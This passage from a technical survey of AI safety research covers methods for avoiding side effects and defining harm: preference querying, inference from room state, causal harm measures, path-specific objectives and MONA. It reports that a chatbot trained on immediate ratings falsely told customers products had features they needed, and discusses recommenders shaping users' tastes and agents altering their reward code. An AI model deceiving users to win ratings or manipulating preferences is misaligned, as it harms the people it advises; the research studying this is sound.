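The agent can avoid delayed changes as well as immediate ones, since it rejects any route on which a forbidden feature changes at any point. But it needs a complete model of what its actions do, and it asks only about listed features. The user also has to foresee the consequences of giving permission. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that can escape if the doors are left open. If the cat is not on the list and the user doesn't think of it, the user may let the agent leave the doors open, and the cat may escape.

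Two later papers change when and how the agent asks. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the agent ask about as few effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent stops work if there is no safe plan, so the method doesn't suit jobs where some damage is unavoidable and the user just wants less of it. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) covers both avoidable and unavoidable side effects. Its agent chooses which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request by weighing the information it expects to gain against the effort of getting it.

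### Reading preferences from a room people have arranged

An agent can also learn something about people's preferences without asking them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or over a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They suppose that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for T steps before the robot arrives. Her reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases, and the robot has to infer the weights, θ. For any choice of θ, the program can calculate how Alice would probably behave. It assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions of similar value but nearly always takes an action that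 is much better than the rest. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the room as the robot finds it, s₀:

p(s₀ given θ) = sum over histories ending in s₀ of p(history given θ)

It chooses the θ that maximises this probability, and the robot acts on a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and its own task reward.

Suppose Alice could have taken ten equally good routes to the door, eight of which would have broken a vase. If she did not mind breaking it, the chance of finding it intact would be 2 in 10. If she minded a great deal, the chance would be close to 1. An intact vase is therefore about five times as likely if she minded a great deal.

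Shah and colleagues compared their method with an agent that followed only its task reward, one penalised for any change in the features, and one that used relative reachability.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apple picking | fail | fail | fail | pass |
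| Batteries, task reward counts the train | pass | partial | partial | pass |
| Batteries, task reward omits the train | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

In the second test, the agent with a penalty for any change immediately broke the toy train to keep it in the same place. The battery tests are the best evidence for learning preferences. A toy train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery, but both penalties discourage using one up because that is irreversible. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences found the train running and one of two batteries gone, concluded that she wanted the train to run, and put in the other battery.

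In the apple test, the task reward was zero and the basket already held two apples, so the robot inferred that it should pick more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The method failed the last test because Alice never had a reason to go near the vase, so finding it unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

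A long history helps the robot learn what not to do, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that somebody was careful. But it can mislead the robot about what to do, because a person who has picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much.

People also value things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which everyone needs but nobody arranged, so the robot wouldn't infer that people want it. Similarly, if no one has yet had to guard against a new kind of harm, the state of the room won't show that people object to it.

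These experiments also relied on a complete model of the environment and hand-written features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned components and applied the idea to simulated robots. Given a single state, their program could reproduce the skill that had led to it. This extends the inference to harder environments, but reproducing a skill doesn't test whether the program avoids side effects.

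### Learning a penalty within a permitted loss

People notice some side effects only after they start using a machine. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) starts with an agent that does its task well but has no information about the harm it causes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a later account of the method, gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because whoever modelled the task left the rug out of the model.

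The agent learns in three steps. It collects feedback on its actions, trains a model that predicts the penalty in situations it has not yet met, and plans again with both the task and the penalty in view. The new plan has to satisfy a strict order of priorities:

minimise the expected penalty, subject to task value ≥ V* − δ

V* is the best value the agent could achieve on the task if it ignored side effects, and δ, the slack, is how much of that value the user is willing to give up.

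Suppose the fastest route takes 20 minutes and crosses the middle of the rug. Another takes 24 minutes and crosses a corner, and a third takes 28 minutes and avoids the rug. With a slack of 5 minutes, the agent crosses the corner. With 8 minutes, it avoids the rug. If avoiding the rug took ten times as long as crossing it, the user might prefer a dirty rug, and could express this by keeping the slack small.

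The slack is in the same units as the task, so a user can set it without deciding how many minutes a given amount of dirt is worth, as they must when setting an impact measure's λ. The method also limits how far the agent's performance can fall, but it doesn't limit the harm. If the only safe route takes one minute longer than the slack allows, the agent will take a harmful one, however severe the harm. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

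The feedback can be a penalty, a yes or no to a proposed action, a correction or a demonstration. The agent can also explore by itself and record the penalties. In tests, the method reduced side effects, but Saisubramanian and colleagues found that each kind of feedback introduced its own bias into what the agent learned to recognise as harmful. Demonstrations, for example, could introduce bias because a careful person never pushes the box onto the rug, so the agent sees few examples of what it should avoid.

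The method covers only side effects that appear immediately after an action. If pushing a damp box over a rug makes the rug mouldy a week later, the person watching will already have approved the push, and the agent will have learned that such pushes are fine.

The 2022 paper also describes avoiding side effects by changing the surroundings, without teaching the agent anything. The agent shows a person some sample routes, and the person makes small changes, such as moving the rug. This can prevent even side effects that the agent could not have avoided in the original room. It works only if the person can predict from the samples where the agent will go and what will happen there.

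### Counting other people's future welfare

A person who objects to a side effect often does so because it gets in the way of something they want to do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task and then others use the same place. On its last step, the agent receives

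α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × average over V of V(s)

where s is the state it leaves behind. Each V is one possibility for how much reward other people could go on to collect from that state, and the average weights these possibilities by their probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. On earlier steps, the agent receives only α₁ times its own reward.

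This resembles the bonus for future tasks in the previous section, but there the agent preserved what it could do itself. Alamdari and colleagues count what others can do, and others may have different abilities. For instance, a tall robot can reach a cup on a high shelf, but a child might not be able to.

In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time in a small simulated workshop. Each had to collect wood and a hammer, enter a factory and make a box, but the factory had only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules. The first learned from a modified reward that included, at every step, a share α₂ of the second agent's reward.

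| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A first agent that was indifferent to the second left with the key, so the second could never finish. Returning the key lost the first agent one point and spared the second a loss of 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent waited while the second used the key, which only shifted an eight-point loss from the second agent to the first.

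Larger coefficients can make the agent intrusive. In another example, the shortest path runs through somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks there. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too. One variant gives the agent no credit for making anybody better off than they were at the start, but the agent might still cause some harm and do just enough good to offset it.

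This approach can handle delay in principle, because V covers everything that happens to other people after the agent finishes. But somebody has to supply V, and Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to estimate it realistically, beyond suggesting observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. People's rewards may also be on different scales, so the designer has to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's. In some settings, the agent can gain by never finishing, because the penalty for what it leaves behind is applied only at the end.

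*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the approach to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up after cooking and not finish the milk if others may need it. The effects of a mess or missing milk are easy to predict from what students usually do in a kitchen, but an effect on a student's health years later would be much harder to include.

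### Rating an outcome before it happens

People who rate a language model's answers for training usually do so at the end of a conversation, before acting on the advice. The rating therefore depends on what the person expects to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives the model an incentive to make people too optimistic. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

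foresight value = average of U over the outcomes the person expects

hindsight value = average of U over the outcomes a simulator predicts

U is the total benefit to the person after the conversation, with later benefits discounted. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving good advice or by making bad advice sound good. It can't raise the hindsight value just by changing the person's expectations, as long as the simulator predicts the outcome of a given choice without access to the conversation.

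Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, the simulator works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and a rater then judges the conversation. In the main task, a shop had three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, but the customer had to ask. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 had a utility of 0.8.

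Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the rater and the simulator. When the rater judged conversations immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. When a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, a chatbot trained on these immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had it, while one trained with simulated outcomes correctly replied that none did.

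The researchers then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. After learning whether the product met the requirement, buyers could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
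|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received similar first ratings, even though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward harmful advice, and that showing raters the outcome helps when the outcome is easy to simulate.

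A shop is a favourable case, because one fact about a product settles whether the purchase was a mistake. In harder cases, the method depends on how well the simulator predicts consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because the errors don't depend on what it tells them. But the chatbot still influences what people choose, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that a choice turns out well, training can reward the chatbot for steering people towards it. If the simulator leaves out a consequence, the raters never see it. Liang and colleagues accept that longer, many-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

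Feedback given in hindsight also doesn't show whether a person's standards have stayed the same, since the agent may have changed what that person wants.

### What people have to notice, and when

Each method needs something different from people.

| Method | What somebody has to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret querying | whether changing a listed feature would lead to harm | before the agent acts |
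| Inference from the state of the room | how to avoid the harm in their own daily life | before the agent arrives |
| Learned penalty with slack | that the action has caused harm | immediately after the action |
| Be Considerate | what others will want to do in the same place | before training |
| Hindsight simulation | whether the simulated outcome is bad | during training, after the simulation |

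Delayed harm makes most of these conditions harder to meet. For example, the graphics driver update would stop the user's lighting tool from working. If the agent asks only whether it may update the driver, the user has to remember the dependency to give the right answer. Feedback straight after the installation would also miss the problem, because nothing seems wrong until someone opens the tool.

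Hindsight simulation makes the user's task easier, since almost anyone can recognise a broken tool when they see one. But the simulator's model of the computer then has to include the dependency, which the user would otherwise have to remember.

Some effects are hard to recognise even after they have happened. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention systems that give advice or recommendations, whose decisions may gradually affect health, mental ability or the climate. A person may notice that they are sleeping badly without connecting it to a recommendation from months before. They mind the effect but can't tell the agent which of its actions to avoid.

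## Defining harm by what the agent caused

People judge a bad outcome partly by what caused it. They may blame a doctor whose patient dies of the medicine, but not one whose patient dies of a disease that no treatment could have cured. Researchers who define harm causally want an agent's objective to reflect this distinction. A plain penalty on bad outcomes doesn't, because it also reduces the agent's reward for misfortunes that would have happened anyway. An objective based only on average results can miss harm altogether, since the average may be good even when the agent has left some people worse off.

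Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the first problem with an AI assistant that manages an investment. Alice has put $80 into shares and can expect $100 back, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. Suppose its objective is the expected return minus 0.004 times the variance, a common way to discourage risk. Leaving the money alone scores 100 − 40 = 60, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, and no multiple of the investment scores above 63. Cancelling scores 80 because it removes all the variance, so the assistant cancels. The objective penalises the assistant for market variance that it didn't cause. The paper shows that no weight on the variance would make the assistant choose the trade that adds $10.

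Their example of a misleading average is a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The recovery rates are

- A: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- B: 0.8.

An agent rewarded for recoveries has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors prefer A because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. With B, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients die when they would have recovered untreated, assuming the allergy is equally common in patients who would and wouldn't recover without treatment.

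### The counterfactual definition

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a number:

harm(a, x, y) = average over y* of max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the agent's action, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility. The designer compares a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. The average is over the outcomes y* that ā might have produced for the same person, given what the actual outcome reveals about them. As in relative reachability, the "max" stops gains from cancelling losses.

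The calculation uses a causal model, as in the gas grill example. A patient who dies after treatment B must have been allergic to it, but might have recovered untreated. The chance of that is still one half, so the harm in this case is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given B die, its expected harm is 0.1. If a patient dies after treatment A, the cure failed and the patient was not one of those who recover unaided. They would have died anyway, so the harm is 0.

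Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the gain in expected utility over the default is always expected benefit minus expected harm. For A that is 0.3 − 0, and for B it is 0.4 − 0.1. To make the agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time:

objective = U − λ × harm

When λ is 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7. The agent now causes an extra unit of harm only if doing so brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

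In the investment example, cancelling would cause Alice an expected harm of about $51, because she would often have received more than $80. The clever trade does no harm, and the agent chooses it when λ is above about 12. Below that, the agent multiplies her stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. The designer therefore still has to choose the weight, which matters as much here as it does for an impact measure.

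### Why a larger penalty on some deaths is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no scheme that sets penalties by action and outcome alone, without a causal model, works in every environment. For example, penalising a death after treatment B more heavily than one after treatment A works as long as B is the treatment that kills.

An objective is called factual if it scores only the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. The theorem concerns a choice between the default action and at least two others, where the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. Under these conditions, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would let the agent maximise the objective with a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining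 the agent in the changed environment doesn't help if the objective stays the same.

The proof relies on pairs of environments with identical statistics but different amounts of harm. In a hypothetical second population, A and B swap roles, so A causes the fatal allergy. Both treatments still have a recovery rate of 80%, so any factual objective gives each the same score as before. If the objective favours A, the agent chooses the harmless treatment in the first population and the harmful one in the second.

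The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are. It also applies to a reward model learned from human feedback, because that model also scores only actions and outcomes. But if doctors notice that patients are now dying of treatment A and change their ratings, they change the objective by adding causal knowledge it lacked, and the theorem no longer rules out a good result.

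### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials, predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default action was not to give the drug.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in harm. A dose with an average improvement 0.2% below the maximum therefore halved the expected harm, and one 2% below reduced it by 90%.

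However, the parameters that Richens and colleagues list imply an expected harm at 19.3 mg of only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an expected improvement of about 10 points, which is why λ had to be so large to change the dose. The figures also depend on an assumption that no trial can check, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time. The model assumes that the random element in each patient's progress would have been the same at any dose. That element then cancels out of the comparison, which makes the harm look smaller than it would if the dose affected that element.

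### A rival definition, and a case of pre-emption

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that asking what would have happened otherwise is too simple a test of causation. They also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

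1. The person's utility is below the default.
2. There is an alternative action such that doing this one instead caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses Halpern's definition of an actual cause. We change the action in the causal model and work out the result, holding any other facts we choose as they actually were. The action was a cause if the outcome is better under at least one choice of fixed facts.

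This makes a difference in cases of pre-emption, where one event brings about a result that another was about to bring about. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone near two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees' camp, mistaking it for the rebels'. If it had held its fire, the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. With holding fire as the default action, the basic formula of Richens and colleagues therefore gives a harm of zero.

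Under the rival definition, the drone harmed the refugees. The rebels did not kill them, because the bomb already had. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Their utility is also below any reasonable default.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a more general version of their formula, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. The designer excludes the path from the drone's action through the rebels' decision. The two approaches differ in how they settle what to hold fixed, since Beckers and colleagues search through every possibility and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

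Each side has found a problem with the other's method. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer didn't. The rival definition holds fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, and on that assumption a rescue would have succeeded. It therefore finds that the officer harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

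Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can tailor the result if they are free to choose the paths, and that nobody has given a principled way to choose them. Richens and colleagues reply that no single formula could fit everyone's judgements. In one case, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from stealing $2. In another, a woman shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal equations, but people tend to think the thief harmed Bob and the woman did not harm the prisoner.

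This is a fair defence of the definition for analysing cases, but it is less helpful for training an agent, because the designer has to choose the paths before knowing which cases will arise. The rival definition avoids that choice, but its search becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small, whereas Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

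### Choosing what to compare with

Both definitions require someone to supply a default. The figures below show the harm of each action in the treatment example once the patient has died.

| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows guidelines and gives treatment B | no treatment | 0.5 |
| A doctor follows guidelines and gives treatment B | treatment B | 0 |
| A doctor fails to give treatment A, which guidelines require | treatment A | 0.6 |
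| A passer-by with no duty of care gives no treatment | no treatment | 0 |

The last two patients both died untreated. The doctor's duty is the only reason the first case counts as harm and the second as a failure to help. Beckers and colleagues criticise the result in the second row, where a doctor kills a patient with the standard medicine and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the comparison here should be with no treatment.

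The choice of default utility also affects what counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a waiter who gets no tip. In America, he has a good claim to have been harmed because tips make up much of his income, but in a European country where nobody expects a tip, he has not been harmed. They regard this flexibility as a strength, since people who disagree about harm can at least identify what they disagree about.

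Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing. Bob compares it with an immediate alert, after which he says he could have swerved round the obstacle. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. The car harmed Bob in both the manufacturer's model and his own, but it strictly harmed him only in his own.

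Whether an agent has caused harm depends on the default behaviour it is compared with, and the choice of default matters every day for an LLM agent that takes over somebody's job. If the default is to do nothing, an agent that ignores an urgent message about a gas leak has harmed nobody. The same agent has caused harm if the default is what a competent employee would do, but the designer then has to work out a default for each kind of job, as with impact measures.

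### Longer chains

Any method that traces harm one link at a time has difficulty with long chains, because causation is not always transitive. Suppose a robot dislodges a boulder, and a hiker sees it coming and ducks so that it flies past. Dislodging the boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but dislodging the boulder did not save it. Both definitions avoid this mistake because they compare the final outcome with an alternative instead of adding up the links. But they need a model that covers everything between the action and the outcome, and errors in that model carry over into the measured harm.

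Delayed harm can go unmeasured when the agent acts many times. Richens and colleagues sketch a version for reinforcement learning that calculates harm at every step, by comparing the reward that followed the agent's action with the reward the default action would have brought at that step. Suppose an agent prescribes a drug that damages a patient's kidneys, and the damage lowers the reward only in week ten. In week one, the reward is the same with or without the drug, so the calculated harm is zero. In week ten it is zero again, because the damage is there whichever action the agent takes that week.

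The agent's ordinary reward still falls in week ten, but the extra penalty for harm never applies. The stepwise baseline has the same gap. As with inaction rollouts, a designer could close it by comparing two whole courses of treatment from the first week.

A definition of harm can also miss a harm that somebody else repairs. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob, who had $1, and that a colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default utility is that of having $1, Bob ends up no worse off than the default, so the definition of Beckers and colleagues does not count the theft as a harm. The path-specific formula does count it, provided the designer excludes the path through the colleague's gift. An agent whose penalty ignored repaired damage could rely on people to repair the damage it causes.

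### Where to stop counting

Courts have long had to decide how far along a chain of events to hold someone responsible. Almost every injury has countless causes by the basic counterfactual test, so lawyers also ask whether an act was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the injury to justify liability.

One limit is foreseeability. In the 1961 *Wagon Mound* case, a ship had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The Privy Council, which heard the final appeal, held that the ship's operators were not liable in negligence for the fire, because a reasonable person would not have foreseen that the oil would burn on water.

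Another limit is an intervening act, such as a free and deliberate choice by someone else, though this does not always break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped and damaged a yacht while their supervisors slept. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, since such damage was to be expected if nobody watched the offenders.

Anthropic makes a related distinction in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to treat direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through the free actions of a third party. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks in. Facilitated harms still count, and Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use its help to hurt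 others, because the possible damage is so great.

Richens and colleagues' formula can express the same ranking. The basic version attributes the whole burglary to the teacher, because it would not have happened without the class. If the designer excludes the path through the student's decision, the teacher's harm is zero. Richens and colleagues suggest giving each path its own λ, with a high value for direct harm and a lower one for harm that passes through other people's actions. Causal influence diagrams, which the next section explains, show these paths as arrows.

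Each limit on which harms count leaves some harms unpenalised. Under a foreseeability limit, the agent is not penalised for harms that nobody would have predicted, which include many of those that designers most want to prevent. If the standard is what a reasonable person would foresee, an agent that foresees more can also knowingly cause harms that the person would not expect, without penalty. If the standard is what the agent itself predicts, training can reward it for not checking what harm its actions might cause.

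If the designer doesn't count harm that results from other people's choices, an agent that publishes a company's staff addresses to complete a directory incurs no penalty when somebody uses them to harass an employee. Counting such harm at a lower weight reduces this problem, but if direct harm weighs ten times as much, an agent incurs a smaller penalty for leading other people to do nine equal harms than for doing one itself. The locksmith comparison suits a teacher with a few students, whereas a widely used model may give the same help to millions of people.

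### What behaviour reveals about harm

Even after a designer has settled on a definition of harm, an observer may want to check whether a trained agent expects its decisions to cause harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much of this an observer can infer from the agent's actions and their outcomes. They assume that the agent acts on an internal causal model and that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

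Suppose every outcome is either good or bad. The expected counterfactual harm is then the probability that the outcome would be good under the default and bad under the agent's decision. If p₀ is the probability of a good outcome under the default and p the probability under the decision,

max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p)

The paper prints max(0, p₀ + p − 1) and min(p₀, p) instead, but these are bounds on the probability of a good outcome under both decisions. Using them to bound harm would give treatment A a harm of at least 0.3, although its true harm is 0.

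For treatments A and B, p₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The true values are 0 for A and 0.1 for B. An observer who knows only the recovery rates can't tell which treatment is harmful, even with unlimited data, because both produce the same data. An agent could behave identically whether it believed that its treatment kills nobody or that it kills one patient in ten who would have lived. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit as the penalty when the causal model is unknown. This avoids underestimating the harm, but it gives both treatments the same penalty.

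Bellot and colleagues also define a causal harm gap, the probability that a decision would have led to a bad outcome in cases where the agent took the default and the outcome was good. They present it as a version of the causal account of Beckers and colleagues, though it does not hold other facts fixed. If treatment is assigned at random, the gap equals the counterfactual harm divided by 0.5, the share of untreated patients who recover. The limits on the gap are then 0 and 0.4 for both treatments, and its true value is 0 for A and 0.2 for B.

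Predicting what the agent will do in a new environment is harder still. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments correctly. Its users then want it to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well. In the first, the new patients do well 80% of the time with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the second, the figures are 40% and 80%. The AI's past choices don't show which model it has learned, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

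Sometimes the data rule out a decision, especially if the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows part of the causal structure. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out anything it might do next.

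## Keeping distant outcomes out of the objective

Impact measures, learned preferences and causal definitions all penalise harm. If the penalty is too small, an agent can still gain by taking a harmful route to its reward. Researchers who favour the fourth approach doubt that anyone can set the right penalty for every such route. They instead change the training so that the agent gains nothing by taking these routes.

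*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a system that recommends articles and earns reward for clicks. It can earn more by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes easier to predict. To penalise the second strategy correctly, the designer would have to write down which tastes people ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues would rather build a recommender that has no incentive to change anyone's tastes.

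### Causal influence diagrams

A designer has to find where a gain comes from before removing it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) does this by drawing the agent's situation as a graph. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow means one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

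Their example is an app that recommends how many calories a user should eat to get fit. The right number depends on how active the user is, which the app can't measure, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to the step count and to fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to the app's decision.

An agent has an incentive to control a variable if influencing that variable can help it reach its goal. Farquhar and colleagues test for this using a criterion from later work by Everitt and others. The incentive can exist only if the diagram's arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. No arrow leads from calorie intake to activity, so the app can't gain by changing how active the user is. If eating less made people too tired to exercise, the diagram would need that arrow,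 and the app could have a reason to influence activity.

### Cutting the path through delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. So is the code that computes the agent's own reward, because an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for doing so.

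Their path-specific objective scores an action as if it had no effect on the delicate state, Z:

objective(a) = expected total reward after action a, with Z as it would have been after the default action ā

In the diagram, this removes every arrow through which the agent's actions affect Z. Richens and colleagues exclude causal paths similarly when they measure harm, but here the designer excludes them from the agent's gains. The agent can still observe Z and respond to it.

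The designer again has to choose a default. The most principled choice is to simulate how Z would change under a trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its present value.

In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
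|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. With the path-specific objective, the program calculates all later rewards as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and then taking the short way is now worth 0 + 0, while the long way is worth 1, so the agent takes the long way.

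A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, since it would have reduced the ordinary agent's total to −1. But the designer would have had to think of barging in advance and decide how bad it was. With the path-specific objective, the designer only has to specify that the person's position is delicate.

The agent also adapts if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Holding the person's position at its present value then leaves the short way open, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent choose actions at random 10% of the time. It occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then used the short way.

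This shows the method's main limit, which Farquhar and colleagues admit. The agent has no reason to push the person in, but also no reason to avoid doing so by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a repository that users can delete only after typing its name. This step prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the repository. A path-specific objective is useful in such a case because it removes the agent's motive to influence the state, and the existing safeguard prevents accidents.

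Path-specific objectives do not protect the vase in the robot's path. The robot breaks the vase because it is in the way, and a broken vase is of no use to the robot. If the program calculated the reward as if the vase were still whole, the robot would take the same route. These objectives therefore deal with harm that an agent uses as a means, but not with harm that is only a by-product.

The same difficulty appeared in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked came back more often, and everyone became more interested in whatever they were shown. The program regularly replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best, which favoured those that made users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues then calculated the scores as if tastes had not responded to the recommendations. Across 100 runs, tastes drifted less, and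 the recommendations were about as accurate.

But tastes still drifted, as they did even when a program recommended articles at random. An accurate recommender strengthens people's tastes by repeatedly showing them topics they already like, whether or not the recommender gains from it. A later section describes how other researchers have measured such shifts.

The method also needs a causal graph and, when effects last more than one step, a simulator or further assumptions. No experiment can show what a reader would click on if they had seen the recommendations but still had the tastes of someone who hadn't.

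### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

With a path-specific objective, the designer has to name the delicate variables in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the agent's incentive to control anything that happens after the current step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In simplified form, the difference from ordinary training is

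ordinary training: maximise r(s, a) + γ × (value of what follows)

MONA: maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

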